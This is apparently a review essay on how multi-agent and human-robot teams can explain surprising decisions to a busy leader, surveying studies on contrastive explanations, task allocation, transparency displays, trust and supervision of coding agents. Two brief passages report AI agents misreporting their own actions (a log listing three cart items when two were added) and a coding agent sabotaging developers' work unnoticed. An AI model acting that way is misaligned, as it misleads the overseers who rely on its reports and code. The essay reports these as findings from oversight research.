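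Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it has money for the shop, but Ann is out. The full answer to why it fetched its own card has six reasons, but only two of them explain why it fetched that card instead of a colleague's.

| Reason | Kind | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
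| It has its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The software uses the foil to filter the explanation. It finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, and drops the goals, conditions and choices above that point because they apply equally to both. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming the questioner would have asked about an earlier action if it had been surprising.

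How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, so the paper's formal definition keeps all six reasons, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. A designer could add a second filter to remove reasons about options that are neither the fact nor the foil.

If the questioner doesn't name a foil, the software lists the actions that could have replaced the fact and keeps every reason that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee example, going to the shop is on that list, so the software returns all six reasons. The leader gets a short answer only if they name the foil or the software guesses it correctly.

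When the foil is known, a contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for the actions in them. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

For the drones, the tree would have one goal, reaching the casualty, and two ways to achieve it. If A were out of service, the method would usefully report that A was unavailable. But both drones are available, so it would report that B is ready and that the coordinator prefers B to A, which the leader already knew from seeing B take off.

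Winikoff notes that designers can add information about how each option affects what the agent values. The coordinator could then explain that B will arrive sooner, but this explanation would still contradict the leader's own estimates of 3 and 5 minutes. A convincing answer has to include the headwind and the mast, so the coordinator would also need to search for missing facts, as model reconciliation does.

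### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff also tested the explanations in an online survey, which received 161 responses. The analysis excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 who gave inconsistent ratings of trust, leaving 104 responses. The second exclusion is a weakness because it removed people based on the same ratings that the study was comparing.

Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and the third saw none.

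People trusted both the robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians with full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which machine. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5. Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation.

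In two of the six scenarios, people who saw the full explanation were less likely to believe that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence, and cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations directly.

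| What the machine did | Contrastive explanation | Participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station with a low battery | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | It was there with the supplies and had not delivered them | Neither clearly |
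| Flew towards the depot to collect supplies | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | Neither clearly |

People preferred the full explanation in the same two scenarios where it lowered their belief that the machine was right. A designer who chooses explanations by asking leaders which they prefer could therefore pick one that makes those leaders doubt a correct action.

Most of these actions hardly need explaining. Few people would wonder why a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and being told that it wants to make pancakes might make them think less of the robot. Nobody in this study had asked for an explanation, and Wang and colleagues found that people want one much more when an action surprises them. The study's results are reasonable evidence against explaining obvious actions, but they give little guidance on what to do when the leader expects one action and sees another.

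The charging scenario comes closest to a surprise, because the drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder. A reader would probably want to know why it wasn't doing that. The full explanation mentioned the low battery, but the contrastive one used the wrong foil and explained why the drone was flying to the charger instead of charging. Winikoff thinks the same problem affected the spatula scenario, where the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

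The full explanations in the last two scenarios also contained an apparent mistake. They described the drone's task as guiding the responder, but it was delivering supplies. The contrastive versions left this out, which may partly explain why they led people to trust the drone more.

The coordinator can reduce the risk of a wrong foil by naming the foil in its answer, as in "I sent B instead of A because A has a headwind and a mast in its way." If the leader was wondering why the coordinator hadn't sent a boat, they can see at once that it answered a different question.

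Contrastive explanations may also help after something has gone wrong. Winikoff cites a 2021 study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss, though they didn't improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. The accountability finding matters for Gillespie's requirement that an inquiry be able to trace responsibility.

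### Comparing whole assignments

In a team, giving a task to one member can change what the others have to do. Suppose that on a calm day the leader's estimates are right, so A needs 3 minutes to reach the casualty and B needs 5. But A can reach a second casualty in 4 minutes and B in 15, and each drone can make only one trip.

| Assignment | First casualty | Second casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's choice: B to the first, A to the second | 5 min | 4 min |
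| Leader's alternative: A to the first, B to the second | 3 min | 15 min |

If the leader asks why drone A isn't going to the first casualty, comparing the two drones on that task alone makes the coordinator's choice look wrong. The explanation is that sending A there would reach the first casualty 2 minutes sooner but the other casualty 11 minutes later.

*Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team* describes a general way to produce such answers. The software adds the question to the original allocation problem and solves it again. For the drones, the addition would be a rule that A must go to the first casualty. The explanation can then compare the new assignment with the original. The comparison is fair to the leader's alternative because the software rearranges the rest of the team around it as well as possible.

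Sometimes the team members are people who care how much work they get. *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) proposes a central allocator that simulates a negotiation among them. The allocator makes the first offer. Whenever anyone rejects an offer, the next member proposes the allocation they like best among those not yet proposed. The allocator works backwards from the end of this negotiation to find an allocation that everyone should accept, because rejecting it would not get them a better one.

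If someone objects and proposes an alternative, the software explains its choice by showing how the negotiation would continue from that proposal. In the paper's example, two people share five tasks. The allocator gives the second person tasks 2 and 5, but this person asks to do only task 5. The software explains that the other person would reject this. The allocator would then offer the second person tasks 4 and 5, which would also fail. The negotiation would end with the second person doing tasks 2, 4 and 5, which is more work than in the original allocation.

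*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes tests with 38 students on two scenarios and 40 on a third. In all three, most participants judged the allocation fair. In the first two scenarios, those who disagreed rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One was only an assertion that the alternative might perform worse and that the others would not accept it. Another listed all the costs for every allocation, and the third showed the negotiation.

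| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion only | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All the costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The assertion was easy to understand but unconvincing, which suggests that "the coordinator prefers B" would not satisfy many leaders. Listing every cost did about as well as the negotiation when there were three tasks, but was less convincing when there were five. Only the minority who objected gave ratings, so small differences between the averages mean little. When students in the third scenario saw the negotiation without the other two explanations, they found it only moderately convincing.

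In simulations, people who underestimated how demanding tasks were for their teammates objected more, and the explanations grew longer. People who overestimated this assumed that their teammates would refuse extra work, so they had no objection to raise. The drone leader makes the first mistake, underestimating A's flight time by 6 minutes and B's by only 2.

A negotiation explains why a member can't expect a better deal, but this doesn't make the allocation good for the team or fair in a wider sense. A nurse who always gets the night shift might accept that every colleague would refuse to swap and still think the rota unjust. The drones have no such interests, so in their case it is enough to compare the outcomes.

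### Which machine should answer?

The leader's question could go to drone B, to the coordinator or to the control station. B's software may have recorded only the order to launch. The coordinator compared the drones, so it has the information about the one it rejected. In general, the node that chose between the fact and the foil should supply the answer.

| Leader's question | Source of the answer | Answer |
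|---|---|---|
| Why is B going instead of A? | Coordinator | A has a headwind and a mast in its way |
| Why did B fly around the quarry instead of over it? | Drone B | Its camera detected a crane |
| Why is B going to this casualty before the one on the roof? | Control station | The leader ranked injured people first |

The leader shouldn't have to know which node to ask. The control station could send each question to the right node and present the answer in one place. It should also store the leader's own instructions because, as the last row shows, an action can surprise a leader when it follows a priority that they set hours earlier and have forgotten.

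To answer later questions, the coordinator has to keep the options it rejected and its predictions for them. A log of only its orders would show that B went, but not what the coordinator predicted would happen if A went. The software could recalculate that prediction afterwards, but it would have to use the wind and smoke readings it had at the time.

### When team members pass tasks to each other

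If task managers may trade resources among themselves, the reason for a change can lie with a member that refused a task.

Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, study teams whose members ask each other to take over tasks. The software agents in these teams decline a request if the member asking is better at the task, if the task is too far away, or if they have much more work waiting. They accept if they have nothing else to do.

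A bare refusal is ambiguous. A person who asks an agent to repair a radar and gets "no" can't tell whether the agent is bad at repairing radars or just busy. If they wrongly conclude that it is bad at the task, they may never ask it again.

Schadd's team first tested the exchanges without people, using five agents that searched a ship for fires and faults. Exchanging tasks according to skill cut the average completion time by 46% in easy scenarios and 43% in difficult ones. Another version also considered distance and workload, but was about 9% slower than the first in easy scenarios and 15% slower in difficult ones. Schadd and colleagues suspect that they set the thresholds badly. An agent that said it declined a task because it was too far away would be telling the truth, but the distance rule may have made the team slower. Leaders who hear only the reason for one refusal would have trouble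 noticing the problem.

The researchers recruited 44 people for the main experiment and excluded eight because of technical problems. Each participant joined two software agents for a ship search and an urban rescue. The agents explained their requests and replies in only one of the two. Afterwards, participants predicted whether an agent would pass a task on, accept it or decline it in new situations.

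People scored an average of 0.74 out of 1 after working with agents that gave explanations and 0.59 after working with agents that did not. With explanations, they also gave more valid reasons for the exchanges, an average of 7.67 compared with 4.67, and mentioned workload about twice as often. This makes sense, since an agent's list of waiting tasks is harder to observe than its current task. Explanations did not make people better at choosing the best agent for a task.

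Schadd and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve the team's performance. To support this, they report ratings, such as how smoothly the collaboration seemed to go, but no completion times for the teams with people. Explanations may have helped without participants noticing. The paper is also inconsistent about mental effort, since its results table shows a significant effect of explanations but its text reports no significant effect.

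In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues measured time in a task where a person and a software agent had to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in the right order. The two could send messages but not see each other. The agent always reported what it observed and did. In one condition it also gave its goal, for example that it was going to a room "to search for an orange block".

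Sixteen people worked under both conditions, averaging 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without. Completion times varied so much that a saving of half a minute could easily have gone undetected. With explanations, participants reported a better idea of what the agent was doing, averaging 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.1 without them. Their ratings for understanding the agent's reasons hardly differed, at 5.9 and 5.7.

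Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, because people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. The agent was also as cooperative as most participants assumed it would be. The researchers propose trying a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one. This would test explanations better, because the agent would sometimes bring the wrong block for a reason its partner couldn't guess.

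These results support having drones in a team add a short reason to every refusal, such as "A declined: battery too low for the headwind." The leader can then predict that A will decline similar tasks until the wind drops. There is less evidence that giving reasons will get help to casualties sooner.

### When no single member made the decision

Some teams learn to work together by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn rewards. This produces a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation. The policy may contain no goals or preferences that could be cited to explain a choice.

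Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain a trained team's policy by observing what the team does. Their software runs the team many times and describes each situation with a list of true-or-false features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. To answer why two robots don't remove an obstacle now, it compares the present situation with those in which they do. A standard algorithm reduces the differences to the shortest logical formula, and a template turns the formula into a sentence. The answer might be that neither robot has detected the obstacle.

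A first version of the software produced answers full of irrelevant facts and sometimes left out a partner that the task required. For example, it might explain that an aircraft rescues the victim when a ground robot has not detected a fire. The researchers therefore added a filter that uses knowledge about the tasks, such as the fact that a rescue needs one aircraft and one ground robot. In several of the larger cases, the software answered in less than four seconds with the filter but failed to answer within an hour without it.

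In a test, 116 people then predicted what the robots would do. They answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Some questions had only two possible answers, so 2.3 may be no better than guessing. The result shows that including facts about the wrong team members can make an explanation much less useful.

This method assumes that one policy controls the whole team with full information. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) covers teams in which each member has its own policy, sees only what is nearby and shares no clock with the others. In such a team, nobody compares the members and chooses one. If drones A and B worked this way, A might have turned back in the wind while B happened to be passing, and it would be false to say that the team chose B because it was faster.

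The software starts with an ordered list of the tasks each member completed. It joins the lists wherever members worked on the same task, which produces a diagram of which tasks must have come before others. Suppose A clears a path and then helps B lift a beam, while C puts out a fire elsewhere. Clearing the path came before lifting the beam, but C could have put out the fire before or after either task.

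The explanations keep this uncertainty. If agents 2 and 4 complete task C together, the answer might be that task A must come first and task B *may* also need to. "Must" is based on a set of simulated runs, so there could be exceptions in situations that never came up in them.

Boggess and colleagues compared their method with one that explained each member separately and combined the results. With the diagrams, presented as tables and rules, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the other method. In a second study, 21 participants used the written explanations to predict what the team would do, and did much better than with the combined explanations on all three kinds of question. The "may" conditions did not slow them down. People can apparently use explanations that include the software's uncertainty.

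However, in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the software found 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which would be of little use to a leader. Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the machines synchronised clocks and recording when each one starts, finishes or abandons a task. The leader could then learn that A turned back at 14:02 and that B took over at 14:03. The times alone would not establish that B went because A turned back, so each drone should also record the reason for its action.

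Both methods describe when a team acts, which can make the team more predictable but doesn't show that its actions are reasonable. Even if no single drone chose B, somebody is still responsible for letting the drones settle the choice collectively.

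## Showing the explanation to a busy team leader

By the time drone B takes off, the coordinator may have worked out which facts the leader is missing and which alternative the leader had in mind. But the leader may be on the radio to an ambulance crew, and even a good explanation can fail if the control station displays it badly.

The display should show what has changed, which options the coordinator compared, and what it predicted for each. It should also let the leader ask for more detail, and object or change the order. Designers could easily neglect this last feature, but leaders haven't really accepted a decision if they can't act on the explanation.

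### A display for the two drones

As B launches, one line appears next to its icon on the map: "B going instead of A. A has headwind and mast. B 7 min, A 9 min." The line takes about four seconds to read, and touching it opens a comparison.

| | B (sent) | A |
|---|---|---|
| Time in clear air on an open route | 5 min | 3 min |
| Headwind | none | +3 min (hilltop sensor, 20 seconds ago) |
| Mast | none | +3 min (survey map) |
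| Smoke | +2 min (lookout camera) | none |
| Predicted arrival | 7 min (6 to 8) | 9 min (8 to 11) |

The first row contains the leader's own estimates, so the leader can see where the coordinator's figures differ. The table gives the source of each fact because a leader who doubts the headwind needs to know which sensor to check. A note underneath could list the 6-minute route across the helicopter approach as forbidden.

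The table has four controls below it: "Send A as well", "Recall B and send A", "Correct a fact" and "Ask about another option". Before the leader confirms an order, the display shows its predicted downside, such as a three-minute delay if the leader recalls B a minute after launch and sends A.

A correct objection can come too late to help. Suppose the leader sees a limp windsock a minute after launch and deletes the headwind. A now needs 6 minutes, so it would arrive 7 minutes after B's launch, at the same time as B. The display should show that switching to A would gain nothing.

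### Three layers of information

Researchers often decide what such a display should contain by using the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Wright, Chen and colleagues explain in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) that the model is meant to support each level with information about the machine.

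| Layer | Content | In the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | B is flying to the casualty |
| 2 | Reasoning | A has a headwind and a mast in its way |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | B should arrive in 6 to 8 minutes, A would take 8 to 11 |

The first layer alone would not help this leader much, because it gives only the action and the goal.

The model also doesn't specify which facts to include in each layer. Designers still need something like model reconciliation to choose them, and can then use the layers to arrange them.

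The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates this kind of real-time display from explanations that look back at a machine's reasoning. Its committee thinks people usually can't absorb long explanations when their workload is high, and that such explanations should wait for quieter periods or reviews after the event. On this view, the leader needs the one-line message during the rescue and can go through the coordinator's ranking method at the debriefing.

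### What the extra layers achieve

In an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in 2016, people managing several unmanned vehicles judged plans that a software agent proposed. According to the National Academies' summary, adding the agent's reasoning to the basic plan increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Participants did not report a higher workload.

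Other experiments have found much less benefit when the machine is wrong. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave students a task very like the leader's. In each of 150 missions, the students chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. Software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave each criterion. A fuller display added bar charts of the scores, with a symbol and a number for each factor, such as rain, that had changed them.

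In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display increased how often students accepted correct advice from 88% to 92%, or about three more correct decisions in every 100 missions. The display didn't significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software in general.

When the software recommended the wrong vehicle, it had left out a factor or miscalculated its effect. Participants could have spotted these errors on the fuller display, because a symbol on the map would be missing from the chart or the number beside a symbol would be wrong. They still caught no more of the errors with that display than without it.

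Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments with this task. On average, participants with the fuller display accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, and had lower workload and higher trust. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice and were still biased towards agreeing.

Two studies using similar vehicle tasks fit this pattern. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that a fuller display made people less likely to reject good advice from an unreliable system, but no less likely to accept its bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing the software's confidence did not help people use it more accurately. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Mercado's result for uncertainty. This may be because a warning that the wind reading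 is old gives people something to check, while a confidence score does not.

For the drone team, the comparison table will probably help the leader accept B quickly when B is the right choice. Designers should not rely on it to expose a broken wind sensor.

### When more information made things worse

Wright and colleagues found that extra information can do harm. Their participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. But when the researchers added information that made the situation more ambiguous, participants became more complacent and performed worse.

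In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, and people decided faster. Perhaps people who can't resolve an ambiguity leave the decision to the machine. If so, "wind reading 14 minutes old" is a poor message on its own, and the display should also suggest how the leader can check the wind, such as by looking at the windsock.

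Where the information appears may matter too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, including work by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In two of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, operators got more information about individual automatic components, some of it beside those components on their usual displays. They responded faster to problems and found the work less complex. In a third, software ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Awareness and workload did not improve, and operators became worse at detecting deviations.

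The reviewers suspect that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. This is uncertain because the kind of automation also changed between the experiments, but the possibility is a good reason to put the drone message on the map rather than in its own window.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a trend in favour of transparency across all 17 experiments. The trend was clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised a machine and could intervene, and unclear when they only watched. Workload rose in only two experiments. However, twelve experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and some samples were as small as ten.

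These experiments often measure situation awareness as a step towards better decisions. The most recent review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A display that improves awareness is therefore promising, but designers still need to measure decisions directly.

### Understanding and workload

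Each extra detail takes effort to read, and each omission may leave out something the leader needs. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, express this as a formula. Let *X* be everything the machine could report, *Z* the simplified version it shows, and *Y* what the person needs to work out. The aim is to choose the *Z* with the highest value of

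*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β × *I*(*X*; *Z*).

Here *I* measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards informative displays, and the second penalises complex ones. A larger β favours simpler displays, so a designer might raise β when the leader is busy.

Suppose the headwind has eight equally likely strengths, and drone B is the better choice at the four highest. Reporting the exact strength takes three bits, but only one is relevant to the choice of drone, so this report scores 1 − 3β. Reporting "strong" or "light" takes one bit and is just as useful for choosing, so it scores 1 − β. The simpler report scores higher whenever β is above zero. This would not always be true if the leader also needed to know how much sooner B would arrive.

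Sanneman and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated tasks by explaining a software agent's goals to people at different levels of detail. In both tasks, people reported higher workload when explanations were more complex, and had a poorer understanding of the agent's priorities when explanations lost more information. A second measure of understanding, based on the agent's behaviour, showed this link between lost information and poorer understanding in only one task. The other task had more complicated pictures, so a well-chosen summary can apparently still fail if designers draw it badly.

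Operators don't always mind extra effort. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that operators who were made more aware of a system's assessments worked harder, but were less frustrated and more satisfied with their own performance.

One option is to let the leader choose the level of detail. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in both of their 2025 experiments by letting participants request the fuller display. Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than always seeing the fuller display or, overall, than always seeing the basic one. They requested the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never requested it.

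Participants asked for more detail when a mission looked difficult, but they didn't ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The drone leader thinks the choice is easy, and people who are confident in a false belief may be the least likely to open the comparison. The one-line message therefore has to include the headwind and the mast, and the comparison should probably open automatically when an action would be hard to reverse.

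### Adapting the explanation to the leader

Leaders differ, so software might do better by adapting its explanations to them. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) tested a simple version of this idea with 46 people. Each led a simulated search and rescue task in which robots gave advice. Kap had first surveyed people to find which explanation style they ranked best for a team leader in each of several situations. One group of participants received those styles, and the other received styles at random.

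| Measure (average) | Random styles | Adapted styles | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Understandability rating | 5.33 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Situation awareness (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Times participants followed advice | 6.17 | 4.70 | Yes |

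People liked the adapted explanations more but did not save significantly more survivors. Kap points out that both groups got the same amount of information, so the adapted styles gave no direct advantage in the rescue. The awareness test was also too easy to show a difference between the groups.

In the last row, the group that reported more trust followed the robots' advice less often. (The medians in the thesis show the opposite, but its statistical test is consistent with the averages.) Kap suggests that these participants understood the advice better and so felt able to reject it. That would be good if the advice they rejected was bad, but the survivor numbers provide little evidence that it was.

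The study adapted the explanations to the role of team leader, so everyone in the adapted group got the same styles. The random group got inconsistent explanations, and the inconsistency may have lowered that group's trust whether or not the explanations suited a leader. When Kap asked participants what had influenced them, they most often mentioned how certain the robot was, its explanations in general and its time estimates. Their mention of time estimates supports putting arrival times in the drone message.

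### How autonomy changes what the leader needs

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation also from Delft, Verhagen (2026) argues that what people need to know about a machine depends on how autonomous it is and how much they and the machine rely on each other. The table below applies this idea to four of the ten levels of automation that Wright and colleagues list.

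| What the coordinator may do | What the leader needs on screen |
|---|---|
| Launch B only if the leader approves | The full comparison, before launch |
| Launch B unless the leader objects in time | The one-line reason, a countdown and the effect of objecting |
| Launch B and then inform the leader | The one-line reason and the cost of reversing |
| Launch B and inform the leader only on request | A record the leader can search later |

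The drone team uses the third arrangement, because waiting for approval would delay the rescue.

In Verhagen's studies of morally sensitive decisions, people preferred being more involved to giving the machine more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences. That added responsibility fits Gillespie's aim of tracing each action to a person, but it could be unfair to a leader who sees the consequences on screen too late to change them.

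Verhagen also helped to design a firefighting robot that works between remote control and full autonomy. The robot proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there itself. Firefighters don't have to steer it through smoke by camera, and they get an explanation for each destination instead of each steering movement. A drone coordinator could likewise explain assignments and leave out small course corrections.

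### Supervising several software agents

Software developers now lead teams of this kind every day. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who run several AI coding agents at once, most often three. The developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. They could not read everything, because a coding agent produces text six to nine times faster than an adult reads, according to figures the paper cites.

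ParallelPilot adds a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on others, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that flags the agents needing attention. Sixteen developers did short, matched sets of coding tasks with and without it. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They reported that keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual tools. Their sense of control and perceived success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly, so the dashboard apparently helped them keep up with the work but not judge or correct it.

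In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined judging more closely through three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants supervised an agent that used a web browser and listed its steps, with summaries. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, people and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, the agent added only two items to an online shopping cart, but its log recorded three and the participant believed it.

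The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

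People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This is a serious problem for Gillespie's requirement, because a leader may understand a machine's approach, find it sensible and still accept a bad result. The display therefore needs to show evidence about the outcome as well as the agent's reasoning. A coding agent's display might show test results next to its summary, and the drones' display might show a live view of the windsock next to the reported headwind.

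Some lessons from robot teams seem to carry over to software agents. Leaders of both kinds of team need a short overview, a clear signal when a robot or agent needs their attention, and quick access to the details. In both settings, a fuller or better display made people faster but did not reliably help them catch errors.

Other lessons don't transfer so easily. A developer can usually pause a coding agent, inspect the finished code and undo it, so explanations can often wait. The drone leader has less time because the casualty's injuries may get worse during a delay. But the leader can check a headwind without trusting the coordinator, while a coding agent's description of its own steps may not match what it did.

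There is still little evidence about steering several software agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an open-source interface for watching and directing groups of long-running agents. Its small user study supports making the agents' activity visible, but the paper leaves experiments with live human steering to future work.

Warnings may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code and said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. A drone display that merely turned red when two wind sensors disagreed might work no better. Showing both readings and asking the leader which one matches the windsock would probably help more.

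## Testing whether explanation preserves trust after a surprise

Gillespie's requirement implies that a leader who understands a surprising action will keep trusting the team that took it. Several recent experiments have tested a similar prediction by having a robot act unexpectedly and varying the reason it gave.

Most of these experiments measure perceived trustworthiness, a questionnaire rating of a machine's ability (competence at the task), benevolence (acting in the person's interest) and integrity (being honest and keeping to principles the person finds acceptable). This rating differs from acceptance, since someone can rate a robot badly and still follow it because there is no other way across a river.

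In the doctoral thesis *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (University of Twente), Kox (2025) defines a trust violation as any behaviour by a machine that lowers a person's trust in it. By this definition, sending drone B could be a trust violation even though it was the right choice. An explanation might prevent the loss of trust, or it might only help trust recover later. Kox points out that people should trust a machine only as much as it deserves, so the aim is not to maximise trust.

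### A robot that left the agreed route

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the requirement. Each of 82 participants, mostly university students, walked through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies, and count red and blue barrels that might be bombs. The robot's job was to find the fastest safe route.

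Participants first saw the planned route on a map and in a video, then followed the robot along it and over a bridge in a training mission. In the actual mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. It had given half the participants spoken progress reports throughout, and when it turned it told them, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." It said nothing to the others, either in training or when it turned.

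Participants rated the robot on an 11-item questionnaire, with a scale from 1 to 7, at four points in the actual mission.

| When they rated the robot | Average of all participants | Advantage of the robot that explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5.1 | None detected |
| Just after the turn | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Before learning the outcome | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| After learning the outcome | 4.5 | 0.8 |

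After the turn, trust ratings fell among participants whose robot said nothing. They stayed about the same for the robot that explained, so here the explanation prevented a loss of trust instead of repairing one. Explaining improved ratings of the robot's ability and integrity, but had no clear effect on ratings of its benevolence. Participants reported no more workload when the robot talked, and counted the barrels just as well.

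The advantage shrank as the mission went on, possibly because people with the silent robot reached the river and saw for themselves why it had turned. The drone leader would not learn the reason by watching B arrive.

The experiment compared a talking robot with a silent one, so some of the difference may come from the voice rather than the reason it gave. The researchers reply that the progress reports made no difference in training, when everything was going to plan. This is a fair point, but a voice may reassure people more when something odd is happening. Including a robot that said only "turning right" would have separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the reason.

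It is also unclear whether the robot had the authority to turn. It was free to look for the fastest safe route, but the researchers had told participants that they must follow the plan strictly, because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. A leader could accept that the river was dry and still object that nobody had told the pilot. The explanation didn't mention this, and most participants seem not to have blamed the robot for it.

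### When the decision turns out badly

At the riverbed, half of each group read on the screen that the team had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The others read that the team was too late and the mission had failed. After this message, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed, which is twice the advantage the robot still had from explaining.

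Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues expected an explanation to reduce the effect of failure, but found no sign that it did. If the two effects add together, the reported averages imply roughly these final ratings.

| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explained | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Robot said nothing | 4.9 | 3.3 |

A robot that departed from the plan without explanation and succeeded was therefore trusted at least as much as one that explained itself and failed, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in the loss of trust from explanations.

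The figure of 1.6 may be somewhat too high. People in the successful groups already rated the robot as more benevolent before it turned off the route, when nobody could have known the outcome. That must be a chance difference between the groups, and it would have carried over into the final ratings.

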